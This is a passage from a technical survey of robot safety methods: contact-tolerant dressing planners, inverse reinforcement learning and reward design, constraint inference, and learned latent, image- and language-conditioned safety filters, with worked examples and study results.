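The robot's own backup action also depends on the setting. Stopping is dangerous on a motorway and may block an intersection, so Inala and colleagues tested one version that pulled over and another that cleared the intersection before braking. Both were always safe with artificial drivers, and the second never stopped in the intersection, though its journey was slightly longer. A hospital robot might similarly need to clear a doorway before it stops.

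### Counting a gentle touch as safe

A robot that dresses someone has to move an armhole along an arm, staying within a few centimetres of it. It can hardly rule out all contact, because it can't predict the arm's movement exactly. Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, kept the uncertainty about the person but changed the failure set. In their definition, a state is safe if the robot isn't touching the person or if the impact is gentle enough. They measure the impact by:

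Ω = (1 + e) ‖v_R − v_H‖ / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

The velocities of the robot and the person are v_R and v_H, their masses are m_R and m_H, and e describes how strongly they bounce off each other. Contact is acceptable if Ω stays below a limit. For example, if a 5-kilogram robot touches a 2-kilogram arm without bouncing and the limit is 1 kilogram-metre per second (made-up figures), their relative speed can be up to 0.7 metres per second. Because the limit restricts relative speed, a robot can move faster when it touches the arm if both are moving in the same direction than if they are moving towards each other.

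Li and colleagues built this definition into a planner, but a filter around a separate policy could use the same failure set. The planner uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error range with each prediction, to learn how a person's hand moves. It uses these ranges to compute ellipsoids that should contain the hand's future positions and velocities. At every planned step, the robot must either stay outside the region where the hand could be or move so that any impact would be gentle at every hand velocity in the predicted range. Each plan must also end with the robot at rest. If the planner can't find a new plan, the robot completes the old one and then stays still.

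Under its assumptions, the method keeps the person safe with probability at least 1 − δ for the whole period of operation, not just for each time step.

Li and colleagues first compared planners in simulation, using 15 patterns of human behaviour and 30 trials per condition. No planner caused an unsafe collision. The planners that allowed gentle contact reached the goal in fewer planning steps than the one that avoided all contact, and a looser impact limit reduced the number further. But their steps took longer to compute because they had to predict the hand's velocity as well as its position.

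Li and colleagues then had a robot pull a sleeveless jacket onto one woman's arm. The robot started with only 16 data points, collected while she dressed herself and the robot stood still. When the robot had to stay within 8 centimetres of her arm, the planner that allowed gentle contact finished in 11 steps and 29.30 seconds, while the planner that avoided all contact needed 49 steps and 223.52 seconds. They suggest that the contact-avoiding planner had to collect much more data before it could predict her arm's movements well enough to stay close without risking a touch.

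This is a large difference, but it comes from a case study of one person. The planner also assumed that her shoulder stayed fixed and her arm stayed straight. The results show that the new definition can make a robot much faster, but not how often the robot would hurt people in normal use.

The probability guarantee doesn't apply directly to the robot in the experiments. The proof requires wide error ranges, which Li and colleagues considered too conservative for completing the tasks, so they fixed the range at two standard deviations on either side of the prediction. The robot had no unsafe collisions in simulation, which is encouraging, but the proof doesn't guarantee this result.

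The proof also assumes that a person's basic movements are deterministic and smooth, even during contact. Li and colleagues call the smoothness assumption strong but consider it valid in practice for a slow robot that yields when pushed. The assumption may fail for patients with tremors or sudden muscle spasms, who are among those most likely to need help dressing.

The new failure set leaves out other injuries as well. If a sleeve catches on a finger, the robot can hurt the person by pulling steadily, without any impact. The method assumes nobody will be injured while the robot is stopped, but stopping doesn't release a trapped arm. An engineer could add limits on pulling force and how long the pressure lasts.

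### Errors that a filter cannot correct

Every filter depends on correct sensing, a valid bound on people's behaviour and the right failure set. Designers can't tell from the filter's formula whether any of these is wrong.

Sensor errors lead directly to unsafe actions. In the example with the 0.5-metre clearance, overestimating the gap by 30 centimetres raises the permitted speed by 0.3 metres per second. Delays also cause overestimates. When the robot and person approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, a measurement that is 0.2 seconds old overstates the gap by 52 centimetres.

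The bound on people's behaviour has to hold for the people the robot will meet. Recordings of past encounters can show that a proposed bound is too low, but they can't prove that nobody will exceed it. Filters that include the robot's belief about a person can narrow the bound as the robot observes them.

Bajcsy notes that roboticists have usually defined the failure set by distance to people and easily detected obstacles. In everyday places, robots also have to avoid spills, fragile objects, areas behind caution tape and the space under ladders. Engineers can update a filter when they learn of a new hazard. In Bajcsy's examples, the computer starts from the old value function and recalculates only part of it, which is fast enough to do while the robot is moving. Other filters use learned representations to include hazards that are hard to describe with coordinates, but in both cases somebody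 still has to identify the hazard.

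## Inferring goals and limits from what people do

A nurse who pushes a trolley the long way round a sleeping patient shows that something is wrong with the short way, even if no rule mentions the problem. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such behaviour as evidence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply a reward, a numerical score for each situation, and a computer searches for the policy that collects the highest total. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and searches for rewards that would explain it. The robot can then apply an inferred reward to routes that nobody has demonstrated.

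Related methods infer hard limits, which could give a safety filter part of its failure set. For both goals and limits, the same behaviour usually fits many specifications, and the robot can consider only those its engineers have enabled it to represent.

### From choices to probabilities

Engineers first choose features, which are measurable properties of a situation, such as the distance travelled or whether a trolley passes close to a bed. A candidate reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. We write w for the list of weights.

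The robot also needs a model of how people choose. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a common one in which people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often but not always:

P(u_H | x, w) = exp(β G(x, u_H, w)) / sum of exp(β G(x, u, w)) over every available action u

G is the total reward the person can collect by taking an action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the model confidence, β, is zero, the model gives every action the same probability, and if β is very large, it predicts that the person will always take the best one. Robots can use the same formula to predict where somebody will walk.

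Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate reward after the robot has seen the demonstrations:

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(w) × product of P(u_H | x, w) over all demonstrated choices

P(w) is the prior, the probability of the candidate before any demonstration.

Suppose the nurse can choose a 10-metre route close to the bed or a 12-metre route that avoids it. Reward A depends only on distance and subtracts 1 point per metre. Reward B also subtracts 1 point per metre, plus another 4 points for passing close to the bed. The short route scores −10 under A and −14 under B, and the long route scores −12 under both. With β = 1, the nurse would take the long route with probability 0.12 under A and 0.88 under B. If the robot starts with equal belief in the two rewards, seeing the nurse take the long route once raises its belief in B to 88 per cent, and seeing it a second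 time raises it to 98 per cent. With β = 0.5, the robot needs to see both trips to reach 88 per cent.

In practice there are infinitely many possible weights, so a computer uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves step by step through the candidates and visits the more probable ones more often. The candidates it visits form a sample from the posterior. The method is slow because the computer has to solve a planning problem for each candidate before it can calculate G.

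### Learning from preferences and corrections

People can also teach a robot by choosing the better of two recorded routes. The choice formula still applies, with the two routes as the options, but the computer only has to score them instead of planning the best route under every candidate. In *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust AI Systems*, Brown reports that his method infers a posterior from a small number of comparisons in a few minutes, where earlier methods would have taken days. The method also compresses camera images into a small set of learned features.

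A physical correction is a third kind of evidence. If somebody pushes the robot onto another path, the robot can infer that the new path is better than the one it had planned. A simple rule moves the weights a small step towards the features of the corrected path:

new w = old w + 0.1 × (features of corrected path − features of original path)

Suppose the robot's reward is −1 per metre and 0 for passing close to a bed, and a nurse pushes it from the 10-metre route to the 12-metre one. The update rule changes the weight for a close pass to −0.1, which is what she wanted. It also changes the weight for distance to −0.8, wrongly treating her push as a sign that she minds distance less. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) covers methods that update every weight at once and methods that update one at a time. Updating a single weight avoids the error about distance,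 but the robot must then infer which feature the nurse had in mind.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even unlimited demonstrations of perfect behaviour cannot identify a reward completely. Doubling all of a reward's weights leaves the best route unchanged, and a reward that is always zero makes every route equally good. Brown and Niekum rule out both cases by requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1, but infinitely many rewards can still explain the same policy.

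The remaining differences matter when the robot goes somewhere new. In the nurse's case, a penalty of 10 points for a close pass explains the long route almost as well as a penalty of 300. Both predict that she will nearly always accept 2 extra metres, so the demonstrations contain almost no evidence about which is right. In another ward, where avoiding the bed adds 50 metres, a robot with the first penalty will drive past the patient and a robot with the second will make the detour.

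Brown and Niekum give a similar example on a grid of white and red squares. One demonstration showed that red was worse than white, but not by how much. Under the most likely reward, red was only slightly worse, so the resulting policy sometimes crossed it. When they adjusted the policy to reduce the loss under less favourable rewards, it avoided the red squares.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

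A robot normally treats a reward that an engineer has written as a complete definition of its task. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as an observation about what the engineer wanted. They assume that she is likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the settings she has in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(c × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in those settings)

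The number c describes how good the engineer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true reward. Calculating this posterior exactly is usually impossible, because the computer would have to plan with every reward the engineer could have written. One approximation compares the written reward with a random sample of others. Another calculates how the robot would behave under the written reward and treats this behaviour as demonstrations.

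An engineer might test the corridor robot in a building with no oxygen tubes on the floor, using a reward that subtracts 1 point per metre and ignores tubes. Adding a 10-point penalty or a 10-point bonus for crossing a tube would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the fact that she left tubes out of the reward is no evidence that they are harmless.

The robot then reaches a ward where it can cross a tube on a 10-metre route or go round it in 13 metres. Crossing scores −20, −10 or 0 under the three candidate rewards, while going round scores −13 under all three. If the candidates are equally probable, crossing has the better average, −10. But its worst score is −20, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case because planning for the average reward ignores the uncertainty about which candidate is correct.

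"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in simulated grid worlds. The training map contained only dirt, grass and a target, but 5 per cent of each test map was lava. In the harder tests, the robot received 50 numerical readings per square and had no lava detector. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. All methods did worse when the written reward depended on a terrain classifier. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled robots that took the reward literally. The intended reward was also harder to infer with inverse reward design, because a reward based on the classifier's output is not a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings. The study modelled the engineer mathematically, so it does not show whether real engineers make the mistakes the formula predicts.

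The caution also applies to anything new, including things that would help. A robot that has never seen an automatic door might avoid it and take a much longer route. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, since a score is high or low only compared with something else. If engineers give the starting position a fixed score of zero under every candidate, the robot tends to stay there when the other scores are very uncertain, even if it is in somebody's way.

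### Inferring that something is forbidden

Some limits are easier to express as a ban than as a penalty. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the robot already knows the ordinary reward, such as one for reaching the door quickly, and searches for bans that explain why people depart from it. Banning some paths makes the remaining ones more probable.

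Take a day room with ten equally good paths to the door, four of which cross a rug. A robot watches eight people, and all of them avoid the rug. With no limit, each path has probability 1/10, so the probability of the eight observed paths is (1/10)⁸. If the rug is forbidden, only six paths remain and the probability is (1/6)⁸. The ratio is:

(1/6)⁸ / (1/10)⁸ = (10/6)⁸ ≈ 60

The observations are about 60 times more likely if the rug is forbidden than if there is no limit, but the probability that the rug is forbidden also depends on how common such limits are. If only one rug in a hundred is off limits, that probability is about 38 per cent after eight observations. Scobee and Sastry give every set of limits the same prior probability, so their method chooses the set with the highest likelihood.

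That choice causes a problem, because every unvisited place gains support in the same way. If the four paths over the rug also cross a strip of bare floor just before it, the evidence for banning the strip is exactly as strong as the evidence for banning the rug. A larger ban can gain even more support. If the eight people used only three of the ten paths, forbidding the other seven makes the observations (10/3)⁸, or about 15,000, times more likely than they would be with no limit. Without some restriction, the best explanation is always that people may go only where the robot has seen them go.

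Scobee and Sastry consider several remedies. Engineers can restrict the search to a library of plausible limits or subtract a penalty for the size of the forbidden set. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the penalty approach as a trade-off between fitting the demonstrations and keeping the set small. The method Scobee and Sastry tested adds one forbidden place, action or feature at a time and stops when the next would improve the fit too little. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from this formulation. None of these remedies can distinguish the rug from the strip of bare floor if the same paths cross both. To do that, the robot needs prior knowledge or a demonstration in which somebody steps on the strip and avoids the rug.

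Scobee and Sastry also analysed recordings of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned an ordinary reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty, then divided the floor into squares about 30 centimetres wide. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others as forbidden. A less strict stopping rule could have found more of the obstacle, at the risk of wrongly forbidding more squares.

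For safety, missing a real limit may matter more than inferring a false one. In a simulated test, the method did not identify a ban on moving diagonally away from the goal, because people would rarely have made that move anyway. Similarly, a robot could watch nurses for months without learning that a treatment room is off limits, if going through it would not have shortened any of their errands. The robot might then go through the room when a new errand made that the shorter route.

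The method also cannot infer a limit unless every demonstration respects it. If one of the eight people had run across the rug in an emergency, the observations would have had zero probability under a ban, and the robot would have rejected the ban no matter how many other people avoided the rug.

### Bounding the cost of a wrong guess

A robot may not need to identify the true reward if its policy performs well under every plausible one. Brown and Niekum measure a policy's loss as the best achievable total reward minus the total the policy achieves. They draw many rewards from the posterior, calculate the policy's loss under each, and use the results to bound a high percentile of the loss.

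The arithmetic is simple if the samples are independent. Let L be the 95th percentile, the loss that 95 per cent of posterior rewards stay below. The chance that 59 samples all fall below L is:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The largest of 59 sampled losses is at least L with just over 95 per cent confidence, while 58 samples would give slightly less than 95 per cent. Consecutive samples from a Markov chain tend to be similar, so engineers need more than 59 in practice.

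Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random navigation tasks with simulated demonstrators. With one demonstration, the bound on the 95th percentile averaged 0.94, and it was above 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. The bound exceeded the true loss in 98 per cent of cases. An older bound, which does not account for how probable each reward is, would have required 23,146 demonstrations to match the new bound's figure after one.

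In a driving simulation, two methods ranked three policies after one demonstration of safe driving. The new bound correctly put a collision-free policy first and a policy that tried to hit other cars last. A simpler method, which compared how often each policy and the demonstrator encountered each feature, put the collision-free policy last. Collisions were rare, so lane choice affected the simpler method's ranking more than collisions did.

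The bound is reliable only if β suits the demonstrator. When simulated demonstrators took a random action 20 per cent of the time, moderate values of β worked well. With β = 50, the method treated their mistakes as deliberate choices and often underestimated the loss.

In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) use the bound to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. They rescale the loss so that 0 means a perfect policy and 1 means acting at random. The robot asks for more demonstrations until the bound falls below a limit the user chooses. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a similar bound to choose which demonstration to request. When Trinh and colleagues let the simulated robot choose its requests this way, it needed about 13 per cent fewer demonstrated situations.

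They also ran a study in which 11 people taught a simulated robot to cross a grid and to drive. With a loss limit of 0.3, the robot ended the teaching after demonstrations in 22 per cent of the situations in the grid and 25 per cent in the driving task. Two simpler stopping rules needed demonstrations in 45 to 69 per cent. The participants gave the resulting policies average scores of 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5, higher than for the other rules, but the difference was not statistically significant. The method worked even though people made mistakes in 14 per cent of their grid demonstrations and 8 per cent of their driving demonstrations. In simulation, the robot stopped too early less than 5 per cent of the time as long as fewer than about a fifth of the demonstrations were poor.

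These results support the method as a way to save teaching time, but its safety guarantee is weaker than the two 95 per cent figures may make it seem. One concerns the share of plausible rewards and the other the risk of an unlucky sample, so neither measures the proportion of patients who will be safe. The loss is also an average over many situations, so a policy with a low loss could still hit somebody on rare occasions unless the reward penalises collisions extremely heavily.

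### When the true reward is missing

All these methods assume that the true reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates. Trinh and colleagues state that their robot must share the demonstrator's features. If it doesn't, more demonstrations can make the robot more confident in a wrong explanation.

Suppose the nurse takes the long route at night because the short one crosses a metal strip that makes the trolley rattle. The robot's features describe distance and closeness to beds but not noise. After five nights, reward B, which penalises closeness, is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times more likely than reward A, so the robot infers with near certainty that it must keep away from beds. Later it drives over another metal strip, well away from any bed, and wakes a whole ward. Every reward in its posterior gives this route a loss of zero, so the largest sampled loss is zero whether the robot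 draws 59 samples or a million.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that the robot also check whether any of its candidates explains the person's behavior well. If none does, the robot should give the demonstration or correction less influence on what it learns. The paper applies this approach to a robot arm with seven joints, using both demonstrations and physical corrections.

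The choice formula shows how such a check can work. Suppose the robot also watches the nurse by day, when noise doesn't matter and she takes the short route. After ten trips of each kind, neither A nor B predicts her choices well. With β = 1, each pair of opposite choices has probability 0.88 × 0.12 under either A or B. With β = 0, which treats her choices as random, each pair has probability 0.25. Over the ten pairs, the data are almost 6,000 times more likely with β = 0 than with β = 1. A robot that estimates β along with the reward would find that its features don't predict her route, and could avoid drawing a conclusion from her choices.

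But the check would have found no problem after the five nights, because Reward B explained all those trips and the estimate of β would have been high. Measuring how well the candidates fit can reveal a missing feature only when the demonstrations conflict with every candidate. Varied demonstrations are therefore more useful than many similar ones, and engineers may have to arrange them.

To handle poor fit, Brown describes a shared-control system that helps a person while it is confident about the person's intent and hands back control when it is not. It then asks for demonstrations so it can add a new reward to its collection. This can expand the set of goals, but a new reward built from the same features would still not include noise.

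### Learning a personal safety filter

A robot can guess less if people show it situations they consider unsafe as well as good ways to do the task. In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this approach in a system called SECURE. It learns a control barrier function h from each person's examples and uses h to filter a policy learned from demonstrations.

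Asking people to demonstrate real injuries would be dangerous, so SECURE uses "near-dangerous" states, which the robot would have to pass through before it could cause harm. A person can move an arm towards a stationary robot to show how close is too close. The system then works as follows:

1. It trains a neural network to make h positive in the safe examples and negative in the near-dangerous ones.
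2. At each step, the task policy proposes a batch of actions. A model of the robot's movement predicts the next state for each, and the filter keeps those that do not let h fall too quickly.
3. If enough actions remain, the robot takes their average, provided that the average also passes the check. Otherwise it takes the safe action closest to the average.
4. If too few actions remain, the system searches more widely, especially along the directions in which it has found unsafe actions.

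Yang and colleagues first checked the learned function on a simple problem with a known answer. After training on 800 safe and 800 unsafe states, the network wrongly classed 4.1 per cent of the unsafe test states as safe. This is a good result for a learned classifier, but a filter using the network would allow the robot to enter those states.

They then compared SECURE with two methods that learn from demonstrations without a safety filter. The table shows results for SECURE and the stronger of those two methods, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL).

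| Task | Completed, AIRL | Completed, SECURE | Dangerous, AIRL | Dangerous, SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car among 16 moving cars | 46.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 4.2% |
| Simulated arm pushing a tall block | 52.9% | 96.6% | 31.3% | 0% |
| Real arm cutting food near a person's arm | 80% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

The filter made the robot much safer without making it less able to finish its task. However, the last row is based on only ten trials per method. A robot that touched the person in a quarter of all trials would still complete ten trials without contact about 6 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues also report that SECURE worked well in simulation with up to half of the safety labels wrong. That result is hard to interpret, because randomly flipping half the labels in a balanced set removes all information about what is safe.

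In a user study, twelve people who were not roboticists each guided a robot arm by hand through five demonstrations of serving coffee. The researchers replayed the movement and paused it at four points, where the participant showed safe and unsafe arm positions and cup angles. Teaching took less than an hour. In a second session, the participants reached for books while the robot placed the cup beside them.

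The researchers trained the task policy and the safety filter each on either one person's data or everybody's, giving four combinations. Each participant tried every combination three times. Participants gave the highest ratings to a task policy trained on everybody's data with a filter trained on their own, scoring it 35.4 out of 42 for safety and 36.4 out of 42 for how safe it felt. The other combinations scored between 31.3 and 35.3 for safety. One participant described the personal filter as "exactly how I defined my comfort zone", while another found the shared filter too cautious.

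None of these differences was statistically significant, so it is still unclear whether personal filters are better. The study also had no condition without SECURE, so it cannot show how much of the participants' sense of safety came from the filter. The ratings suggest that people without training in robotics can teach a usable filter in under an hour.

Participants judged distances from a stationary arm, so their labels may not apply when it moves. Someone who accepts a motionless cup at 20 centimetres may want more room when it is moving towards her face. The labels also don't establish that the robot can always stop in time, which a valid barrier function requires. Yang and colleagues therefore claim "empirical safety assurances rather than absolute safety guarantees". They also note that the system treats every state in a task demonstration as safe, so a participant who carelessly swings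 the cup past somebody's head would teach the robot that this is acceptable.

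## Limits given by labels, images and words

Most people can recognise a spill in a photograph, but few could write a formula for one. Whether medicine cups slide off the corridor robot's tray depends on their weight, how full they are, the friction of the tray and how sharply the robot brakes. An engineer would have to measure and model all of this to write a margin function by hand. The unsafe arm positions that Yang and colleagues' participants demonstrated would not capture the limit either, because the same position can be safe or unsafe depending on what the cup is doing. Roboticists have therefore built safety filters that accept a limit as labels on recorded images, a picture of the outcome to avoid, or a sentence.

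### A filter that learns from labelled spills

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, start from camera images instead of positions and speeds. Their latent safety filter works as follows:

1. An encoder, a neural network that already extracts useful features from photographs, compresses the camera images into a latent state z. In the hardware test, z described 256 patches of the image with 384 numbers each.
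2. A world model takes the last three latent states and the robot's actions and predicts the next latent state.
3. People label recorded images as failures or not. A small classifier, ℓ(z), learns to be positive for safe images and negative for failures, so the states where it is negative form the failure set.
4. A computer solves the reachability equation, with ℓ as the margin function and the world model as the dynamics. Reinforcement learning approximates the value function V and a safety policy that keeps V as high as possible.
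5. Before each action, the world model predicts the next state. The safety policy takes over unless V is above a small threshold there.

The classifier learns by minimising a penalty. For some positive number m, each safe image adds max(0, m − ℓ(z)) and each failure adds max(0, m + ℓ(z)). Without m, a classifier that always returned zero would have no penalty.

People only have to label failures they can see, because the fourth step works out when failure becomes unavoidable. In a simulated test, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. The classifier first detected a failure at step 28 of one recording, when the red blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

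This equation uses the outcome that the world model predicts, or the average if the model allows for several, whereas the worst-case filters assume an opponent. It therefore doesn't account for somebody knocking the robot's arm unless the model has learned to predict that. Nakamura and colleagues note that engineers could make the filter more cautious by using the worst of several sampled outcomes instead.

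### The test with bags of sweets

For the hardware test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills.

They then applied the same filter to two policies that had learned from human demonstrations. The strong policy learned to lift the bag by its middle. The weak policy learned to lift it by the closed end, from demonstrations in which the researchers had sealed the opening so that nothing fell out. When the bag was open, lifting it this way usually emptied it.

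| Policy | Runs with a spill, no filter | Runs with a spill, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Strong | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The filter also made the spills smaller. The weak policy alone often lost about 85 per cent of the bag. With the filter, it spilled four times, losing a single sweet in three of them and 24 per cent of the bag in the fourth. The strong policy worked as well with the filter as without it, so the filter was not simply blocking movement. The filtered weak policy had only 15 runs, so its true spill rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 55 per cent.

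In the simulated block task, the unfiltered policy knocked over a red block in 36 per cent of 50 runs. The latent filter reduced this to 20 per cent, and the robot completed its task in all the other runs. A second filter, which estimates the probability of failure, reduced failures only to 28 per cent with a loose threshold. A stricter threshold reduced them to 22 per cent but left 70 per cent of the tasks unfinished.

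Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter in changed scenes. It had been trained only with red bags on a wooden table, but it still prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. In one of these tests the safety policy took over, but too late. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as bags, but the world model predicted that they would move like the old ones.

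The method also needs recordings of failures, because the world model cannot predict outcomes unlike those in its training data. A hospital could spill water from a tray 150 times to collect this data, but it could not make frail patients fall for the same purpose.

### When the world model wrongly predicts a safe future

A world model can wrongly predict that a dangerous action is safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one on images of a small car that never entered a forbidden region. When they tested an action that would take the car into the region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The filter uses these predictions to calculate V, so it would have permitted the action.

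Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar is a poor safeguard, because the wrong prediction resembles the training images. In tests on the car, a filter using this check recognised only 56 per cent of unsafe states. Seo and colleagues instead check whether the step leading to the prediction is familiar. They train several networks to predict the next latent state from the present one and the action, then compare the predictions. These tend to be similar when the networks were trained on similar steps, but can diverge on unfamiliar steps, where there is no data to bring them together.

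Each network predicts a bell curve instead of a single value, which separates lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness. The disagreement, D, is the entropy (a measure of spread) of all the curves combined, minus the average entropy of the separate curves. For two curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, the measure works out as:

D = ln[2 / (1 + exp(−d²/4σ²))]

Suppose two networks predict where a cup will be, and their predictions are 4 centimetres apart. If each curve has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, D is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. If each has a standard deviation of 4 centimetres, D is only 0.12, because both predictions are uncertain and the curves overlap much more.

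The filter then treats excessive disagreement as a failure:

new margin = min{ ℓ(z), s(D_max − D) }

D_max is the highest disagreement the filter accepts, and s is a positive scaling factor. The reachability calculation can now steer the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them, as it does with spills.

Seo and colleagues set D_max by conformal prediction, using recordings they kept out of training. This limits false alarms by guaranteeing, with a chosen probability, that nearly all the steps in a new but familiar recording will stay below D_max. It does not guarantee that an unfamiliar step will exceed the limit. In the car test, whose training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states with the calibrated limit and 43 per cent when the researchers raised it by 0.3.

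They also tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The table shows results over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Steps with an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Latent filter with disagreement limit | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

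The disagreement limit cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary latent filter, but the robot spent far more of its time under the safety policy's control. A variant that did not separate lack of knowledge from randomness failed slightly less often, in 18 per cent of runs, but ran out of time in 28 per cent.

Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm to replay 50 Jenga recordings in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed less often with the new filter than with the ordinary one. A failure rate of one in five in the simulated task is still high, and the researchers point out that a prediction can be wrong even when the situation is familiar and the networks agree. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances.

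### Showing a picture of the outcome to avoid

A latent filter trained to prevent spills cannot enforce a new limit without new labels and further training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply a photograph of an unwanted outcome while the robot is in use. Its filter then keeps the robot away from states too similar to the photograph.

It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, a for the present state and b for the photograph:

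similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Comparing the raw latent states works poorly because two images can have similar lighting or backgrounds without sharing a hazard. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train another network, a projector, to extract the features that matter for safety. In simulation, a filter without the projector classed 48 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 8 per cent for the full method.

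The filter also needs a threshold for when two images are too similar. Agrawal and colleagues again use conformal prediction to set it, this time with collected pairs of images that should count as the same failure. With 99 such pairs and a miss rate of 0.1, the threshold would be the 90th highest similarity. A new pair showing the same failure would then exceed the threshold at least 90 per cent of the time, if it is exchangeable with the old pairs. A lower miss rate gives a lower threshold, so the robot keeps further away. The guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the value function, which still comes from approximate reinforcement learning.

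During training, the computer picks random images from the world model's data and treats each as a possible limit. This lets a single filter learn to avoid many outcomes. In the car simulation, the filter kept the car safe in 92.4 per cent of the starting states where safety was possible, about the same as a latent filter trained for one fixed obstacle (90.8 per cent).

In the hardware test, an arm swept chocolates across a table with a brush. Each photograph showed chocolates in a place where the user did not want them. The researchers replayed 30 recorded sweeps towards such places, and the filter let the chocolates come closer than the permitted distance less than 2 per cent of the time. In a further test, they chose a place between two regions for which they had trained separate fixed filters. *AnySafe* recognised the new limit, but none of the fixed filters did.

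This shows that the filter can interpolate between places it has seen. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that it adapts only to images from the world model's training, so a photograph of an entirely new kind of accident may not work. A photograph, like a demonstration, also leaves unclear which of its features is the problem. The projector in the sweeping test had learned similarity from the position of the objects alone. If a nurse showed such a robot a photograph of a broken cup beside a bed, it would learn to keep cups away from that spot, although she may have meant that it should not break cups anywhere.

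### Naming the limit in a sentence

A written instruction can specify the relevant feature. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that takes instructions such as "avoid the milk box" along with camera images. Its encoder comes from π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a robot policy that turns images and a written instruction into movements). The encoder combines the images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions in one latent state, so the safety value of the same scene can change with the instruction.

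The failure set depends on a formula the researchers wrote as well as on the sentence. During training, a simulator measured the distance from the arm to the named object, and any distance below a threshold counted as a failure. The filter learned to connect the words with this kind of limit. To enforce "do not spill" in the same way, it would need a formula or labels for spills.

The researchers tested the filter in 50 simulated scenes per task. In one task the robot moved a block to a goal, and in another it wiped dirt from a table. To separate perception errors from control errors, they also trained a version that received the exact positions of the objects and a code for the limit.

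| Measure | No filter | Exact positions | Images and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block task: hit a forbidden object | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Block task: completed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping: hit a forbidden object | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 8.6% | 6.4% |

These results are much weaker than those for the spill filter. The wiping robot still hit forbidden objects in most scenes and hardly cleaned anything. Poor vision explains only part of this, because the version with exact positions also did badly.

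The filter did respond to the words. In the block task, the robot touched a familiar object in 26 per cent of scenes if the sentence named it as forbidden and in 74 per cent if the sentence left it out. For objects that were absent from the filter's training, such as a moka pot, the figures were 52 and 60 per cent, and this 8-point difference could easily be chance in a test of this size.

Transfer was better in a third task, where the robot had to stack three blocks in an order given by instructions such as "grasp the red cube". With the filter, it followed the order in 80 per cent of scenes with familiar colours and 82 per cent with new ones. Without the filter, it never followed the order. New colours may be easier than new objects because the robot only has to choose between similar blocks. With four blocks, the rate was 64 per cent for familiar colours and 44 per cent for new ones.

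### Policies that receive a limit but do not ground it

Engineers could state the limit in the policy's instruction instead of using the filter. This works only if the policy grounds the words, meaning it connects them to the objects and movements they refer to.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, tested this as part of a benchmark of 200 simulated household tasks. Each task has a safety specification in temporal logic, and software checks it at every step. In the Jar tasks, for example, the robot must close a jar before lifting it:

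(not lifted) W closed

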